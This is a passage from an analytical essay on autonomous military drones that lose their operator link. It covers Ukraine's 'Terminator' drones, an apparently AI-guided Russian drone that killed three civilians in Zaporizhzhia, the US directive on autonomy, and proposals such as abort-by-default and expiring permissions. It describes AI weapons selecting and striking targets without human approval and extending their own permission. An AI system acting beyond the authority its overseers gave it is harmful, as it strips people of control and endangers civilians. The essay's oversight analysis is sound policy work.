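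The accounts disagree on why the drones had no link. Small Wars Journal reports they cut it themselves, while Homeland Security News Wire writes that they "were cut off". Kokhanovskyy's words suggest none was ever intended. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert, told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" is software that takes over when communication is lost. He explained that at long range the operator often cannot see the target, because it is below the radio horizon or the enemy is jamming the link.

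If the operators launched the drones knowing that nobody could reach them, they gave the drones almost unlimited discretion. As Kokhanovskyy described it, "Everything it sees will be killed." If the software takes over when the link fails, losing contact triggers autonomous targeting, and a Russian jammer could cause a piloted drone to start choosing its own victims.

Nobody watched the attack, and Ukrainian forces later sent piloted drones to inspect the area. They concluded that the ten attack drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Such a search can't establish whether a soldier had his hands up when the drone selected him. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, and that officials at the same press event mentioned talks with companies about relaxing the ban. If the ban already applied in 2024, the test needed an exception.

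### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. According to drone experts and Ukrainian officials cited in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. It then chose its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

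These claims rest on wreckage from this attack and others in the city:

| Finding | Who reports it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for contact with an operator, but a camera | Ukrainian investigators | Nobody was steering by radio |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian officials and experts | The same |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | Ukrainian investigators; Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs of two other drones | The drone could process images on board |
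| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | It navigated by landmarks |
| Code with types of target, such as propane tanks | Ukrainian officials | It selected its own target |

The minicomputer alone is weak evidence, because it costs a few hundred dollars and investigators have found it in several types of Russian weapon. The missing antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Only the code distinguishes such a drone from one that selects a target, and its contents are known only through Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS considers the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. She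 told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

The drone hit a wall on its way, so the deaths may have resulted from poor steering rather than a mistaken choice of target. With a link, an operator might have steered it away from the wall. But people had entered the petrol station as its destination, and local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was deliberately aiming at such civilian objects. With perfect targeting, the drone would have carried out that order more accurately.

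Ukraine says Russia has tested these drones in the city since May. Ukrainian forces are also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

### What the American directive requires when a link fails

If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons explicitly barred it from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced that version, has no separate clause on lost communications.

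Part of the old rule survives in the definitions. A weapon that normally attacks only targets an operator has selected, but can select its own in another mode, counts as autonomous and needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. The directive would therefore require senior officials to approve an American "Terminator mode", but would not forbid it.

Under the general rule, a weapon must break off or ask for input when it cannot finish within the intended time, area and other limits. A failed link does not by itself put the weapon outside those limits. When the patrol drone's commander withdraws her release at 13:10, the drone is inside its area and has 50 minutes left, so its software would detect no breach. The strike would still go against her intentions, and under the directive it would be an unintended engagement if she no longer meant the radar to be a target.

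The directive requires builders to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including failures caused by degraded communications, but states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. The weapon's designers and reviewers therefore decide how to balance *V* and *L*. The directive defines supervised weapons by their operators' ability to intervene before damage becomes unacceptable. Operators need a communications link to intervene, but the directive does not specify whether the weapon must stop when that link fails. The pending revision could settle this.

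### Abort by default

Oktenli's 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute proposes a stricter default. Before a high-stakes action, the system would have to wait for a limited time and abort if nobody confirmed its authority by the end of it. The drone might find the radar at 13:10, ask for confirmation, circle for two minutes and turn back if no answer came. Preferably, hardware outside the AI system's control would enforce this.

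Whether an action needs a person's approval would depend on the stakes. A drone could gather more sensor data or change its position without asking, but it would need approval to attack near protected civilian infrastructure. It can act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort. If the link is down, it cannot hand over the decision, so it aborts a high-stakes action once the holding time runs out.

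The proposal is easier to apply than the decision rule because it doesn't need *q*, the number that is hardest to know without contact. Someone only has to sort actions by *L* before the mission. But it treats a 1% chance of a lapse the same as a 50% chance. Oktenli doesn't test the design or discuss the possibility that an enemy could jam the link to make every weapon abort.

He does answer the objection that such checks slow a force down. In his view, commanders will only send autonomous weapons into a fight if they can limit what the weapons may do, so the checks let a force use the weapons' speed. This argument is convincing for a force that is still deciding whether to trust its weapons, but less so for one that is already losing drones to jamming every day.

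### The price of aborting

The revised American targeting doctrine states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. In Ukraine, the pressure to use autonomy comes from jamming and from the danger to drone pilots, who have become prime targets. A force whose drones all turn back when the link fails may be unable to complete most of its attacks.

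Suppose a force sends 100 drones, 60 lose their links, and each of those has a 5% chance that its permission has lapsed. If all 60 abort, the force gives up, on average, 57 permitted strikes to prevent three unpermitted ones. If the value of a permitted strike (*V*) is 1 and the harm of an unpermitted one (*L*) is 10, aborting is the wrong choice, because it gives up 57 units of value to avoid 30 units of harm. If *L* is 50, the three strikes would do 150 units of harm, and aborting is right even though the force loses more than half of its attacks. Aborting can therefore be the better choice even when it loses a battle, so the claim that it loses battles doesn't settle the argument without an estimate of *L*.

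The commander is badly placed to make that estimate alone because she bears the consequences of a missed target, while civilians may bear much of the harm from a wrong strike. The enemy will also jam communications more if jamming works, so a default that does little harm in the first month may do a great deal in the sixth.

Some experts whom Kramer describes go further and argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone that can check its target before striking is safer than a shell that cannot. The comparison is fair when the drone replaces a shell fired at the same target, but weaker when the drone searches for an hour, because the order to launch it has much more time to become outdated than an order to fire a gun.

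### Fixed targets and expiring permissions

One way to avoid the choice between aborting and full autonomy is to fix the target before the link can fail. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Tan, the drones had enough AI to continue after losing the signal and detonate on impact. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could likewise pursue a selected target without a data connection. The machine then checks only a physical condition, whether this is still the object the operator chose.

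That works well for a parked bomber. In a harder example from Tan, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether each tank the drones find still belongs to the group the commander selected. A drone that assumes it does has extended its own permission.

Another option is a permission that expires. Like the pre-issued tokens discussed earlier, it works without a link for a set time and then fails closed. Until then it stays valid even if the commander has changed her mind. The decision rule can set the time, which is 23 minutes in the first row of the table and nearly two hours in the second. To stop the attack, an enemy has to jam the link until the permission expires, rather than for just a few minutes.

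A permission can also shrink in steps. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, argues that permissions should narrow when a critical input becomes unreliable, and that an expired approval must be renewed on current evidence. If the patrol drone loses its link, it might be allowed to strike for 20 minutes, then only to track the radar, then only to fly home.

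A drone that has lost contact with its commander could return home or fly on until it regains contact, provided that it keeps its weapon locked on the way. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can do either when jamming cuts off its satellite navigation. At short range, some pilots in Ukraine already control their drones over fibre-optic cables, which a radio jammer cannot block.
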